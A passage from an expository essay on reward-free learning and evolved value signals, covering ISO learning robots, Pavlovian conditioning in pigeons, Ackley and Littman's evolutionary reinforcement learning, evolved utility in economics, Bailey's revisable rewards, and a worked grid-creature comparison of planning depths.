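One remedy is to predict what would happen if the creature stayed where it was, and to correct the prediction only when it does stay, so that an escape leaves the prediction unchanged. Robots can learn such conditional predictions, such as how much load an elbow motor will bear if the arm keeps moving to the right. But a prediction that depends on the agent's own action is already a small piece of a world model, and Porr and Wörgötter found a remedy that works without a world model.

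### Learning that stops when the reflex is silent

Their method is called isotropic sequence order learning, or ISO learning. The creature has a heat sensor and a light sensor, and each signal passes through a filter that turns a brief pulse into a wave that rises and then dies away. Call the filtered heat signal u₀ and the filtered light signal u₁. The movement command v is their weighted sum:

v = ρ₀u₀ + ρ₁u₁

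At birth, ρ₀ is 1 and ρ₁ is 0, so that only heat makes the creature withdraw. Each weight then changes in proportion to its own filtered input multiplied by the rate at which the output is changing. For the light, this is

dρ₁/dt = μu₁v′

where μ is a small learning rate and v′ is the derivative of v. When heat arrives, the output rises steeply while some of the light's wave is still present. Both factors are positive, so ρ₁ grows. If the light regularly came on after the heat, ρ₁ would fall. After enough pairings, the light alone produces a withdrawal early enough to avoid the heat. The method is "isotropic" because every input follows the same rule, and the heat signal is special only because it starts with the largest weight.

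Once the creature escapes in time, u₀ stays at zero and the output is just ρ₁u₁. If learning is slow enough for ρ₁ to be nearly constant during one encounter, the total change in the weight is

μρ₁∫u₁u₁′dt = μρ₁[u₁²/2] = 0

because the wave begins and ends at zero. Whatever the weight gains while u₁² is rising, it loses while u₁² is falling. Porr and Wörgötter reach the same result by analysing the signals' frequencies. In their simulations, the weight roughly held its value at a low learning rate after they switched off the reflex input, but it continued to grow at a higher one.

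Porr and Wörgötter's *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex* distinguishes ISO learning from temporal-difference learning by when each stops. Temporal-difference learning stops when the prediction matches the signal, so if the signal disappears, the prediction must too. ISO learning stops when the reflex input is silent, and it keeps what it has learned.

The drawback of this solution is that the reflex is inactive both when the creature has escaped the heat and when there was no heat to escape. If the light on some part of the grid stopped being a sign of heat, a creature with ISO learning would keep fleeing from it, because nothing would reduce the weight. A creature with temporal-difference learning would soon stop wasting energy this way. Which method leaves more copies therefore depends on how often the warning signs change and how harmful a burn is.

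Porr and Wörgötter also worked out what the learned response should converge to. In the notation of control engineering, it approaches

−P₁⁻¹e^(−sT)

Here P₁ describes how the surroundings and the early sensor alter a disturbance before the agent registers it, and P₁⁻¹ reverses that alteration. The factor e^(−sT) delays the response by T, the time between the early and late signals, and the minus sign makes the response oppose the disturbance. The agent therefore learns to cancel the disturbance at the moment it would have triggered the reflex. Porr, von Ferber and Woergoetter (2003) describe this as learning the inverse controller of the agent's own reflex in *ISO Learning Approximates a Solution to the Inverse-Controller Problem*. The proof requires a reflex that already works and disturbances that are short compared with the reflex's reaction time.

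### Robots that learned without a reward signal

Porr and Wörgötter tested ISO learning outside a simulation on a wheeled robot, 16 cm across, in a 240 by 200 cm arena with three obstacles. The robot drove straight ahead unless something disturbed it. Three collision sensors triggered a built-in reflex to back off and turn. Two infrared range finders could detect an obstacle from about 15 cm away, but at first they had no effect on the motors. Because the time between detection and collision varied with the robot's path, each range finder fed ten filters with different time courses.

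The robot learned to avoid obstacles after at most 20 pairings of the two kinds of signal. In the run the paper describes in detail, the last collision happened after 85 seconds. The weights kept changing slightly after that, because the signals from the two range finders were still correlated with each other. The robot usually ended up driving around and steering away from obstacles, but sometimes it stopped in front of one or rocked back and forth. Porr and Wörgötter accept this as a proper solution, since a robot that has stopped doesn't collide with anything.

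The same method can produce approach behaviour. In *Sequence-Learning in a Self-Referential Closed-Loop Behavioural System*, Porr (2003) simulated a robot with two light sensors in a world with bright spots. When one sensor entered a spot, a reflex turned the robot towards that side. When the robot reached the centre, the spot vanished and another appeared elsewhere, as if the robot had eaten food. Each spot also gave off a sound from its centre, which the robot could detect from a distance with two microphones.

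At first, the robot found the spots only by chance. After learning, it headed straight for the sound and entered each spot centrally, so both light sensors responded at once. The turning reflex depended on the difference between their signals, which was now zero. The robot had learned to approach the spots by making this reflex unnecessary. The weights levelled off at about step 24,000, but Porr stopped adding spots at step 24,500, so the flat weights after that are weak evidence that learning had finished, and the change in the robot's path is better evidence.

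Porr warns that an observer would probably describe this robot as planning how to get a reward, although it has neither a plan nor a reward signal. An observer can predict its path well by assuming that it seeks bright spots, but the robot computes only the difference between two light readings, the difference between two sound readings, and a weighted sum of their filtered values.

### A set point without a written goal

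In control engineering, a set point is the value that a feedback system works to maintain, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. The collision robot's set point is the state in which its collision sensors are inactive, because its reflex acts whenever they are active and stops when they are not. Learning then gives the robot new ways to stay in that state. Porr and Wörgötter call this the desired state, but no component of the robot labels it as desired or gives it a score.

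This is enough for an implicit preference in a limited sense. The robot reliably ends up with silent collision sensors from different starting conditions, whether by steering, stopping or rocking. Porr's analysis also shows that if a disturbance to the learned weights brings the reflex back, further learning opposes the disturbance. A plain reflex does neither, because it only responds to collisions one at a time.

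The collision signal could be seen as a punishment, and Porr and Wörgötter admit that their robot behaves as if punishment guided it. They argue that the signal is mathematically the same as any other input, and that the robot never compares its output with a target. Their description of what the robot computes is right, but the engineers chose a reflex that backs away from obstacles. Part of the goal has therefore moved from a reward function into another part of the design, as it did with the running robot that gained energy by moving forward. Porr suggests leaving the design of the reflex to evolutionary algorithms. On the creature's grid, selection would shape the reflex, and nobody would have to decide which sensor readings the creature should avoid.

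The preference is also narrower than a preference for survival. A creature that stood still in a cool cell would satisfy its heat reflex but starve, so it also needs its other reflex, which moves it towards food. In Porr's simulation, the approach and avoidance signals are added together in one steering command, and nothing in the robot evaluates the result. If the creature works in the same way, its willingness to risk heat for food is a by-product of the strengths of the two signals.

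### When the response itself is wrong

Pavlovian control can change only the timing of the creature's response, which is always to withdraw. If the cell behind the creature turned hot whenever the light came on, while its own cell stayed cool, the creature would see the light, back away and burn itself. Because heat followed the light, the prediction would grow stronger, and the creature would back away even more reliably next time. ISO learning is a little more flexible, as the robot's different solutions show, but it also needs a reflex that works.

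Pigeons make a similar mistake. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit up a small disc, called a key, shortly before giving pigeons grain, which the birds got whether or not they pecked the key. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of the 70 birds pecked it within 160 trials, and that most started between trials 20 and 40. The pecking did no harm, so this experiment couldn't show whether the birds were able to stop.

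Williams and Williams changed the procedure in 1969 so that a peck cancelled the grain for that trial. The pigeons pecked less but did not stop, an effect called negative automaintenance. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one bird in their first experiment obtained more than 90% of the available food. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red key, where pecking cancelled the grain, with a white key, where grain came equally often regardless of pecking. The birds were sensitive to the difference but still pecked, so they were not simply unaware of the rule.

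Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, model this as a competition between Pavlovian control and instrumental control, which learns from rewards which actions pay off. The probability that a bird holds back from pecking is

P = σ(μ[(1 − ω)q − ωv])

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The quantity q is how much more food the bird has learned to expect from holding back than from pecking, and v is how much food it expects when the key lights up. The weight ω is the share of control that belongs to the inborn peck, and μ (here unrelated to the learning rate in ISO learning) determines how sharply the bird's choices follow the total.

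With enough experience, q approaches 1, because holding back always brings food and pecking never does. The expectation v approaches P, since the bird eats only when it holds back. If μ is 5 and ω is 0.2, the bird holds back about 95% of the time. If ω is 0.8, it holds back only about 38% of the time and loses most of its food. With no instrumental control, it would hold back about 24% of the time. The expectation never disappears, because food follows the light whenever the bird holds back, and v rises again. The creature's avoidance also fails because its response prevents the event that would confirm its prediction.

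Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high in real animals because evolution has refined these responses over a long time. Moving towards a sign of food usually gets an animal food, but experimenters can create many situations where it doesn't. Hershberger found in 1986 that chicks could not learn to run away from food when that was the only way to reach it. In an older experiment by Köhler, dogs released far from a fence ran around it to get food on the other side, but dogs released close to the fence ran straight at the food and failed to reach it.

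Most of this evidence concerns approaching food. Dayan and colleagues note that there are few comparable tests of avoidance, partly because animals respond to danger in several ways, including fleeing, freezing and fighting. In one report, squirrel monkeys punished for biting a restraining leash tended to bite it more. This fits the same pattern but is much weaker evidence than the pigeon experiments.

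### Adding reward-based control

Engineers have recently tried to combine the speed of Pavlovian responses with the flexibility of learning from reward (instrumental learning). In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), Guidi, Shan and colleagues use features of radio signals as cues that warn or attract simulated agents, such as drones, in an unfamiliar area. The cues bias the agents' choice of action without determining it, and the design also includes a planner. These agents adapted faster than agents that had only instrumental learning.

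*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version, with a signal that makes the agents conserve energy when their batteries run low. In simulated searches for a hidden target, the combined system learned faster than standard reinforcement learning and spent less time in regions of high uncertainty. Because the Pavlovian part only adds to the value of each action, a value learned from reward can outweigh it, which corresponds to ω below 1 in Dayan and colleagues' terms.

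These agents can correct a bad response because their designers gave them a reward function. The creature on the grid has none. Unless it has inherited some evaluation of its own that can train its behaviour, only selection can correct a bad response, by favouring descendants with a different reflex.

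## How evolution can build a value signal inside the agent

A creature that backs into a hot cell whenever the light comes on could correct its mistake if something inside it registered that backing away had made things worse. Its sensors already detect the drop in energy each time, but that reading has no effect on behaviour unless some mechanism uses it. The survey *Learning and evolution* compares the feedback available to evolution and to learning. Natural selection depends on one number per life, the number of offspring, while an individual's sensors supply readings throughout its life that show only very indirectly how well it is doing. The survey suggests that evolution may be able to turn such readings into a reinforcement signal that the agent generates for itself. This would be an evolved value signal, an inherited internal evaluation of situations that guides learning or choice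 and that was shaped by selection rather than written by a designer.

### Ackley and Littman's two networks

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their method is called evolutionary reinforcement learning, and Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe it in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. An agent dies if its energy runs too low or a predator catches it.

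Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network takes in what the agent senses and picks a move to one of the four neighbouring cells. The evaluation network takes in the same information and rates how good the situation is with a single number. The genome contains the evaluation network's weights, which stay fixed for life, and the action network's starting weights, which learning changes.

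At every step, the agent evaluates its situation and compares the result with its evaluation from the step before. Learning makes the last action more likely in similar situations if the evaluation has risen, and less likely if it has fallen. The altered action network then picks the next action.

Suppose the creature on the grid inherits this evaluation:

E = 0.5 × smell + 0.01 × energy

Smell runs from 0 to 1 and energy from 0 to 100. At a smell of 0.4 and an energy of 50, E is 0.70. The creature uses one unit of energy to step north, where the smell is 0.6. E rises to 0.79, so the creature becomes more likely to step north when it senses the same things again. If it backs into a hot cell and loses 20 units of energy, E falls by 0.2, and it becomes less likely to back away when the light is on. It can unlearn a harmful response within its lifetime, which Pavlovian control could not do.

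Eating shows how selection can determine what an evaluation contains. When the creature eats, the smell drops from 1 to 0, which lowers the evaluation E by 0.5. A meal worth 60 units of energy raises E by 0.6, so the net gain is 0.1 and the creature learns to eat. A creature that inherited the weight on smell but no weight on energy would learn to approach food and then leave it uneaten. It would probably starve before copying itself, so its evaluation would not be passed on.

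An agent in Ackley and Littman's world can reproduce once it has stored enough energy. It either copies its genome with random changes or mixes its genome with a nearby agent's to produce offspring. The genome doesn't include anything the parent learned, so a newborn starts with slightly altered versions of its parent's evaluation and inborn behaviour and has to learn the rest for itself. The experimenters wrote no fitness function, so an evaluation spreads only if the agents that learn from it leave more copies.

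### Inherited goals and inherited behaviour

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both learned and evolved with populations that did only one. Mitchell and Forrest report that the measure was roughly the average time until a population died out. Populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) reports that the original study also included agents with fixed random networks and agents that moved at random, but gave no statistical tests or measures of variation.

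Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, to more than three million steps, and looked at how much the genes related to approaching food varied between agents. Mutation keeps altering every gene, so if a gene stays nearly the same across a population, changes to it are probably harmful. Early in the run, the genes that made the evaluation network rate nearby food as good varied little, while the starting weights of the action network varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Approaching food had become inborn, and the inherited goal that agents had used to learn it mattered less.

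They interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which learning indirectly helps a useful behaviour become inborn. Learning doesn't alter genes, but it keeps agents alive when their inborn behaviour is only partly right, and mutations can then complete that behaviour. Mitchell and Forrest explain the effect with a simple model by Hinton and Nowlan. The genome sets each of a network's 20 connections to present, absent or learnable. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of present and absent connections is correct, and each network gets 1,000 random guesses at its learnable connections.

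A network with ten correct inborn settings and ten learnable ones has about a 62% chance of finding the answer. With eleven correct and nine learnable, the chance rises to about 86%, so each additional correct setting helps. Without learning, a network with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection has no gradual improvement to favour. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, evolution found fully correct inborn networks only when the networks could learn.

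Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect in Ackley and Littman's world or measured its strength, and the evidence comes from one population. Ackley and Littman also reported an effect they called shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. If newborns already head for food, a network that wrongly rates food as bad does less harm, so it can accumulate mutations. The agents might then behave well while carrying values that would train an inexperienced agent badly.

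### The same world in 2026

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt Ackley and Littman's world and published the code. Their grid has 100 by 100 cells with carnivores, plants, walls, and trees where agents can hide. A move uses 0.3 units of energy, and a plant can restore up to the maximum of 100. An agent needs 60 units to reproduce and uses 50. Each network has 28 inputs, which cover nearby objects in the four directions and the agent's own state.

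They also built agents that use short lists of rules in place of neural networks. Each list has two clauses, each with a condition and a preferred response. The second clause takes effect to the extent that the first doesn't apply. The conditions are gradual, so learning can adjust them in small steps. For each type of agent, the researchers ran 4,000 simulations of at most 2,000 steps and recorded when the population died out. They then estimated survival curves, which show the share of populations still alive at each step. In the means below, populations that reached the limit count as lasting 2,000 steps.

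| Type of agent | Mean survival in steps | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Neural, learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neural, evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |
| Neural, neither | 905 | 3.3% |
| Rules, learning and evolution | 1,277 | 22.6% |
| Rules, learning only | 1,149 | 13.8% |
| Rules, evolution only | 1,013 | 6.4% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |

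The neural agents ranked in the same order as the original agents. Learning and evolution together did better than learning alone, and evolution alone did far worse than either. Neural populations that only evolved died out even sooner than populations that moved at random, probably because mutation did more harm than selection could undo in so short a time. Ackley and Littman's long run lasted more than 1,500 times as long as the new experiment, so the new results provide little evidence about what evolution can eventually achieve.

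Rule-based populations that both learned and evolved lasted 202 steps longer than neural populations that did the same (95% confidence interval 180 to 223). Rule-based populations that only learned still outlasted those neural populations by 74 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that the form of a policy can matter more than adding evolution. But they replaced both the evaluation network and the action network with rules, so it's unclear from the comparison whether the rules improved the agents' behaviour directly or gave them better values to learn from.

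Learning alone works surprisingly well even when evolution hasn't shaped the evaluations that guide it. This may be because useful values are more likely to arise by chance than useful behaviour. To rate nearby plants as good, the evaluation network needs the right sign on four weights, one for each direction. The action network encodes its move in two output bits, so it needs the right sign on eight weights to head for plants. If the signs are random, the chance of getting them all right is 1 in 16 for the evaluation network and 1 in 256 for the action network.

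Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo formally define each agent's task as finding the policy with the longest expected lifetime. However, their rule-based agents learn only from the sign of each change in their own evaluation. If an agent's evaluation rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and then falls back to 0.5, the agent receives three positive signals and one negative signal, even though its evaluation ends where it started. Maximising lifetime is therefore an observer's description of these agents, and at best an approximate one.

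### Values against instructions

Economists have similarly asked why people evolved preferences and not just inborn instructions for the behaviour that evolution favours. They describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much the individual values it.

An agent needs only fixed instructions when its environment stays the same. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, say that guiding an agent's choices is trivial if each action's chance of success never changes, because evolution only has to attach a reward to the right action or a penalty to the wrong one. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, similarly argue that selection could have fixed how much time an animal spends on each food and foraging place if the best ones had stayed the same for long enough.

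An individual can observe where food is, even when its location changes too quickly for selection to follow. It can't easily observe the long-run effects of a balanced diet, but selection has tested these over many generations. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, therefore propose that evolution supplies the knowledge that food is good and the individual learns where to find it.

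For example, suppose a creature makes 20 foraging trips in its life, and that food grows on cells of only one colour during that time. One type of creature inherits the instruction "go to red cells". Another inherits the value "a rise in energy is good". It tries the colours in random order and stays with the first one that feeds it. The average number of meals per life is:

| | Food always on red, never on blue | Food on red or blue, equally often | Food on green, a new third colour |
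|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Value and learning | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19 |

In the constant world, the learner wastes half a trip on average, so the instructed type does better even if learning has no other drawback. If food is on red in a fraction c of generations, the instructed type gets 20c meals on average and does better only when c is above 97.5%. Even this comparison overstates how well the instructed type does, because the first generation born when food grows elsewhere may starve entirely. The learner can cope with green cells, although none of its ancestors saw one, because it inherits a value for energy rather than colour.

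Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies this kind of problem as a bandit, a repeated choice between options whose payoffs are unknown at first. Individuals whose utility function comes from the expected rate of producing offspring can adapt quickly to any set of payoffs. They need only a simple rule of thumb that uses this utility, not beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves a converse, that if a rule gives the best evolutionary result for every possible set of payoffs, its choices must reveal the same utility function.

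The converse concerns rules that act as if they were maximising a utility. An observer could infer that utility from the choices, but the rule need not contain a variable for it. The theorem also covers only rules that succeed under all payoffs, so it doesn't apply to a creature that does well on one particular grid.

Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticises Robson's scenarios for ignoring relevant ideas from other evolutionary work. These scenarios show when values would be an advantage, but they don't show that a particular species evolved them for this reason.

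### Why food and not offspring

Robson and Robalino argue that, even if offspring are what count in evolution, a creature that inherited only the value "having offspring is good" would have too few offspring to learn everything else from them. In their example, option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. Option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more offspring, and chooses at random if they tie. It commits to A, the better option, only two times out of three.

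An individual with an inborn preference for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average. The experimenter averages 14/9, not counting the trials. The difference is about 7% per generation, so if the two types started in equal numbers, the type with the inborn preference would outnumber the experimenters by about two to one after ten generations. The experimenter would need more than 20 trials of each option to reduce its risk of a wrong choice below 1%, and few animals have that many chances. A value placed on food, by contrast, gives feedback after every meal.

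Samuelson and Swinkels argue that detailed inborn knowledge of how food leads to offspring is much harder to evolve than a taste for certain foods. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour the ones whose taste leads to the most offspring, however complicated the reason. An inborn understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require a search through far more possibilities.

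### The best values for an agent that makes mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels also show that the best value signal for an agent with limited understanding generally differs from fitness. In their model, an agent decides whether to accept an option, such as eating some food. It succeeds, for example by surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it doesn't. It never observes p and q directly. It receives a noisy signal about each, and applies the same rule to both signals to produce estimates p̂ and q̂. The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of y from the act of eating, so it eats if

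y + p̂ > q̂

Suppose the creature on the grid meets two kinds of food equally often, and underestimates the benefit of eating because it has never lived through a famine:

| | True p | True q | Estimated advantage of eating, p̂ − q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on a cool cell | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| Food beside a hot cell | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.35 |

If y is 0, the creature values only success. It refuses both foods and succeeds 80% of the time. If y is 0.1, it eats the safe food and refuses the dangerous food, which raises its success rate to 85%. If y is 0.4, it eats both, and its success rate falls to 70%. So the creature succeeds more often if it places a small value on eating for its own sake than if it values only success, which is what selection favours.

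A creature with accurate estimates would reach 85% with y at 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that valuing success alone is best for an agent that processes its information perfectly, and is best for other agents only by coincidence. The best value of y depends on the agent's particular errors, so two agents with different misunderstandings can need different internal rewards, even if they live in the same world and selection favours the same outcome for both.

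The added value should therefore reflect only the benefits the agent doesn't already take into account. Samuelson and Swinkels note that an animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship. The error matters only when the agent is nearly undecided, because a small change in y doesn't affect its other choices.

This can produce values that look irrational. Samuelson and Swinkels consider a person who might hunt for meat, or might already have a steak in front of them. A hunter's judgement that a trip is too dangerous is fairly reliable, because hunting conditions change quickly and people can learn about them. People are less reliable when they judge that food is plentiful and the steak can be left, because a famine can follow many good years. A high fixed value on steak would encourage reckless hunting, while a low one would make people too ready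 to leave food uneaten.

In the model's solution, the person gets moderate pleasure from eating steak and feels some discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten. The discomfort affects the choice at the table but not the decision to hunt. The value of an option therefore depends on which alternatives are in sight, and no single number for steak would describe the person's preferences.

### Rewards that parents revise

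Ackley and Littman's evaluation weights change between generations only through mutation and mixing. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested a faster method, in which parents revise their reward function before passing it on. The simulated animals, called Ents, look for food, avoid damage and reproduce in a three-dimensional world. They learn by a standard reinforcement learning method, and their reward is a weighted sum of seven components, including food, offspring, pain and collected coins.

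Bailey chose the starting weights by hand, with 1 for reproduction and 0.3 each for food and coins. An Ent inherits its mother's weights and a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its own totals with this record. If it has collected more coin reward than expected, it passes on a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation, and if it has collected less, it passes on lower ones. The same rule applies to the other components except pain, whose weight stays fixed.

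The coins were useless, and collecting them took time away from eating and reproducing. In a preliminary experiment with fixed behaviour, populations were safe at up to 30 coins every ten seconds but always collapsed at 50 or more. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10 coins, either slowly, reaching 107 after 10,000 seconds, or faster, reaching 150.

All 80 populations with a fixed reward function died out, whether or not they could learn or their bodily traits could evolve. Learning delayed the collapse, but the agents were still learning to pursue the same reward. When mothers could revise the weights and bodily traits stayed fixed, 10 of 12 populations survived the faster increase and 8 of 10 survived the slower one. The average weight on coins fell from 0.3 to 0.04 or less. Letting bodily traits evolve at the same time did not always help. Nine of 12 such populations survived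 the slower increase, but none of 12 survived the faster one.

Bailey also changed what the coins did. When they worked as vitamins, adding energy and making reproduction more likely, their weight rose to the maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. When they worked as a weak poison, their weight fell to about 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived the slower increase. All 12 populations given a stronger poison at the faster rate died before they could adapt. In another test, Ents that had never encountered coins started with a weight of 0.001. The weight rose to 1 when the coins were vitamins and stayed near zero when they were useless.

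The revision rule by itself doesn't favour useful rewards, since a mother who wastes time on coins passes on a higher weight for them. The weight fell because mothers who collected fewer coins had more offspring. This was not ordinary selection between inherited values, because all the Ents shared one learned policy, whatever their own weights on coins. An Ent's weight only affected the rewards that trained that policy.

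Much of the change probably came from the transmission term of the Price equation, because the most successful mothers' revisions reached the most offspring. Bailey's experiment is good evidence that differences in reproduction can change a reward function in a particular direction. Ackley and Littman's design is a clearer case of selection acting on inherited values, because each agent's evaluation trains that agent's own behaviour.

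### Has the reward function only moved?

It is fair to object that all these systems still have a reward function, which has merely moved into the genome. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network assigns a number to each situation and trains the agent, so it does the job of a reward function. Any agent that learns from evaluations also needs some inherited standard. If it learned how to evaluate, that learning would need its own standard, and the chain must end with one the agent didn't learn. A system can therefore start without a written reward function and produce agents that have an inherited one.

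Building the value signal inside the agent lets selection set some of the signal's content, although designers still decide a good deal. Ackley and Littman gave every agent a separate evaluation network and a rule for learning from it. Bailey listed the seven things an Ent could find rewarding, and the revision method can't add to that list.

Sheneman and Hintze (2017), in *Machine Learned Learning Machines*, left more of the mechanism to evolution. Their agents had networks of logic gates, some of which could change during life in response to feedback that the agents had to generate themselves. The agents navigated a grid in which arrows showed the way to a goal, but the four controls could map to the four possible actions in any of 24 ways. Each agent had to work out the current mapping without being told whether a move was right.

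After 500,000 generations, agents from 225 of 300 runs with these gates could reach the goal. They reached it about five times on average, and the best reached it about nine times. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers stopped the gates from changing, which shows that the agents were using their internal feedback. The researchers selected agents for reaching the goal, so the experiment had a designed objective, but nobody specified which sensations should count as good or bad.

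Bailey argues that one can't read the underlying goal from the evolved weights. For example, the weight on food might rise to its maximum mainly because eating more starves out a second species that competes for space, rather than because food is what the population most needs. An observer could tell from the weight what trains each Ent, but not why that reward had spread. In the vitamin experiments, the weight on ordinary food fell from 0.3 to between 0.04 and 0.13. The Ents still needed energy, but they were getting it from vitamins.

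Evolved values are also hard to interpret because, in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, they compensate for what the agent fails to understand. A low value can mean either that an outcome is unimportant or that the agent already pursues it for other reasons. An observer might also examine the wrong signal. In Robson and Samuelson's *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (2011), evolution can favour a difference between the utility that drives a choice and the utility the agent experiences afterwards. Where shielding has occurred, an observer could read every weight in the evaluation network correctly and still predict the wrong behaviour, because the agent's inborn action weights now largely determine what it does.

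## What a world model and planning add

A creature with an evolved value signal can unlearn a bad habit, but only after the habit has drained its energy. If it also had a world model, it could predict where each move would lead, rate that outcome with its inherited evaluation, and reject a bad move before making it. This suggests that the gap between having no reward function and doing no optimisation narrows as agents gain mechanisms like these, and perhaps closes once they can plan.

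We can test this by changing the grid so that either a wall blocks the creature's usual path to food or its usual food becomes harmful. Psychologists have used both kinds of test since Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rodents. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains the reasoning behind them. An animal that relies on stored values has to repeat the trip before it changes its choices, while one that works out its choices from a model of the maze can change them as soon as it knows about the wall or the harmful food.

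### Five versions of the creature

Suppose the smell of food is 1 on the food's cell and falls by 0.2 with each cell of distance. The creature has always walked straight to the food, but now a wall three cells wide stands across its path, and the smell passes through it. The creature stops at the wall, two cells from the food, with 40 units of energy. The way round takes six steps, and the first two lead away from the smell. Each step or push against the wall uses one unit, and a meal adds a net 60. In the other test there is no wall, but eating the food drains 20 units, though it smells the same as before.

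The versions that evaluate situations use the same inherited rule as before, E = 0.5 × smell + 0.01 × energy.

| What the creature has | What it computes | Wall across its path | Harmful food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | Which neighbouring cell smells strongest | Pushes against the wall | Keeps eating |
| Reflexes and prediction | Also a forecast that triggers a reflex early | Sets off sooner, then pushes against the wall | Keeps eating, unless the poison triggers another reflex |
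| Evolved value signal and learning | Whether its last action raised E | Gets round only by chance | Learns not to eat, but still walks to the food |
| World model and one-step choice | E after each possible action | Stays at the wall | Refuses to eat, but still walks to the food |
| World model and planning over several steps | E at the end of each sequence of actions | Walks round if it looks five steps ahead | Leaves for safe food if its plans reach that far |

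With only reflexes, the creature pushes towards the strongest smell until its energy runs out. Pavlovian control lets a learned sign of food start the same approach earlier, but the creature still ends up at the wall. Poison doesn't weaken this approach, because the creature still correctly predicts that food is coming. It would learn to back away only if the poison set off another reflex, such as withdrawal from pain, because the smell would then become a warning.

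An evolved value signal, E, lets the creature learn from eating poison. When the creature is on the food's cell with 40 units of energy, E is 0.90. After a poisonous meal the smell is gone and energy is 20, so E drops to 0.20 and the creature becomes less likely to eat. It has to learn quickly, because a second poisonous meal would kill it. It also keeps walking to the food, since every step towards the smell raises E by 0.09.

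At the wall, this learning hinders the creature. Pushing lowers E by 0.01, but a step sideways lowers it by 0.11. Stepping back in front of the wall raises E again, so the creature becomes more likely to return there. It gets around the wall only if it moves past the end by chance. A learner with a long-run value function could credit the first two steps with the meal that comes later, but only after making the trip several times.

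A world model speeds up the response to poison. Once the model includes what the poison does, the creature predicts that eating will lower E from 0.90 to 0.20, and it refuses the food wherever the food appears. The model is less useful at the wall. The creature correctly predicts that pushing will leave it in place with E at 0.69 and that stepping sideways or back will lower E to 0.59, so it keeps pushing.

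Looking further ahead solves this problem. On the way round, E falls from 0.70 to 0.59 and 0.48, rises to 0.57, 0.66, 0.75 and 0.84, and reaches 0.94 after the meal. The detour still looks worse than pushing three steps ahead, at 0.57 against 0.67, but better five steps ahead, at 0.75 against 0.65. So a creature that plans five steps ahead goes round on its first attempt, if its model covers the cells on the way. This takes much more computation, because four possible moves give 1,024 sequences of five steps, and each further step multiplies that number by four.

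But planning doesn't correct a poor evaluation. Suppose the creature is standing on the poisonous food's cell and the nearest safe food is eight steps away. If it plans nine actions ahead, it leaves, because staying would leave E at 0.81, while walking to the safe food and eating it would give 0.92. If it plans only seven actions ahead, it stays where the smell is strongest and starves, and it would even walk round a wall to reach that cell.

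The creature fails here because E gives weight to smell, which the simpler versions need. A creature that looks one step ahead and values only energy would have no reason to prefer one direction to another, because every step uses one unit. A creature that looks seven actions ahead could manage without valuing smell. It would walk round the wall to reach the meal and have no reason to approach poison. Selection would therefore probably reduce the weight on smell as planning improved. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's result that evolved values compensate for what an agent fails to work out.

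A creature that compares predicted values of E and picks the action with the highest is optimising, even if it looks only one step ahead and no designer wrote the rule for E. But it is optimising E, not survival. Better planning makes the creature more effective at getting whatever E favours, but only selection or further learning can bring E closer to what keeps creatures alive.

### What passing the tests can show

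A creature can pass one of these tests without planning. Russek and colleagues simulated several learning methods in mazes. In their version of the changed-food test, an agent explores a maze without reward, then learns that one cell holds a reward by being placed there repeatedly. The researchers then check whether it heads for that cell from the maze's starting point. In the detour test, they place the agent next to a new barrier, so that it learns about the barrier only from there, then return it to the starting point.

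Temporal-difference learning failed both tests, even with a single step of look-ahead. An agent with a full world model passes both. Between these lies a method called the successor representation, in which the agent stores how often it expects to visit each cell, with later visits counting for less. The value of a situation s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) w(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the discounted number of expected visits to cell s′, w(s′) is the value of being there, and the sum covers all cells.

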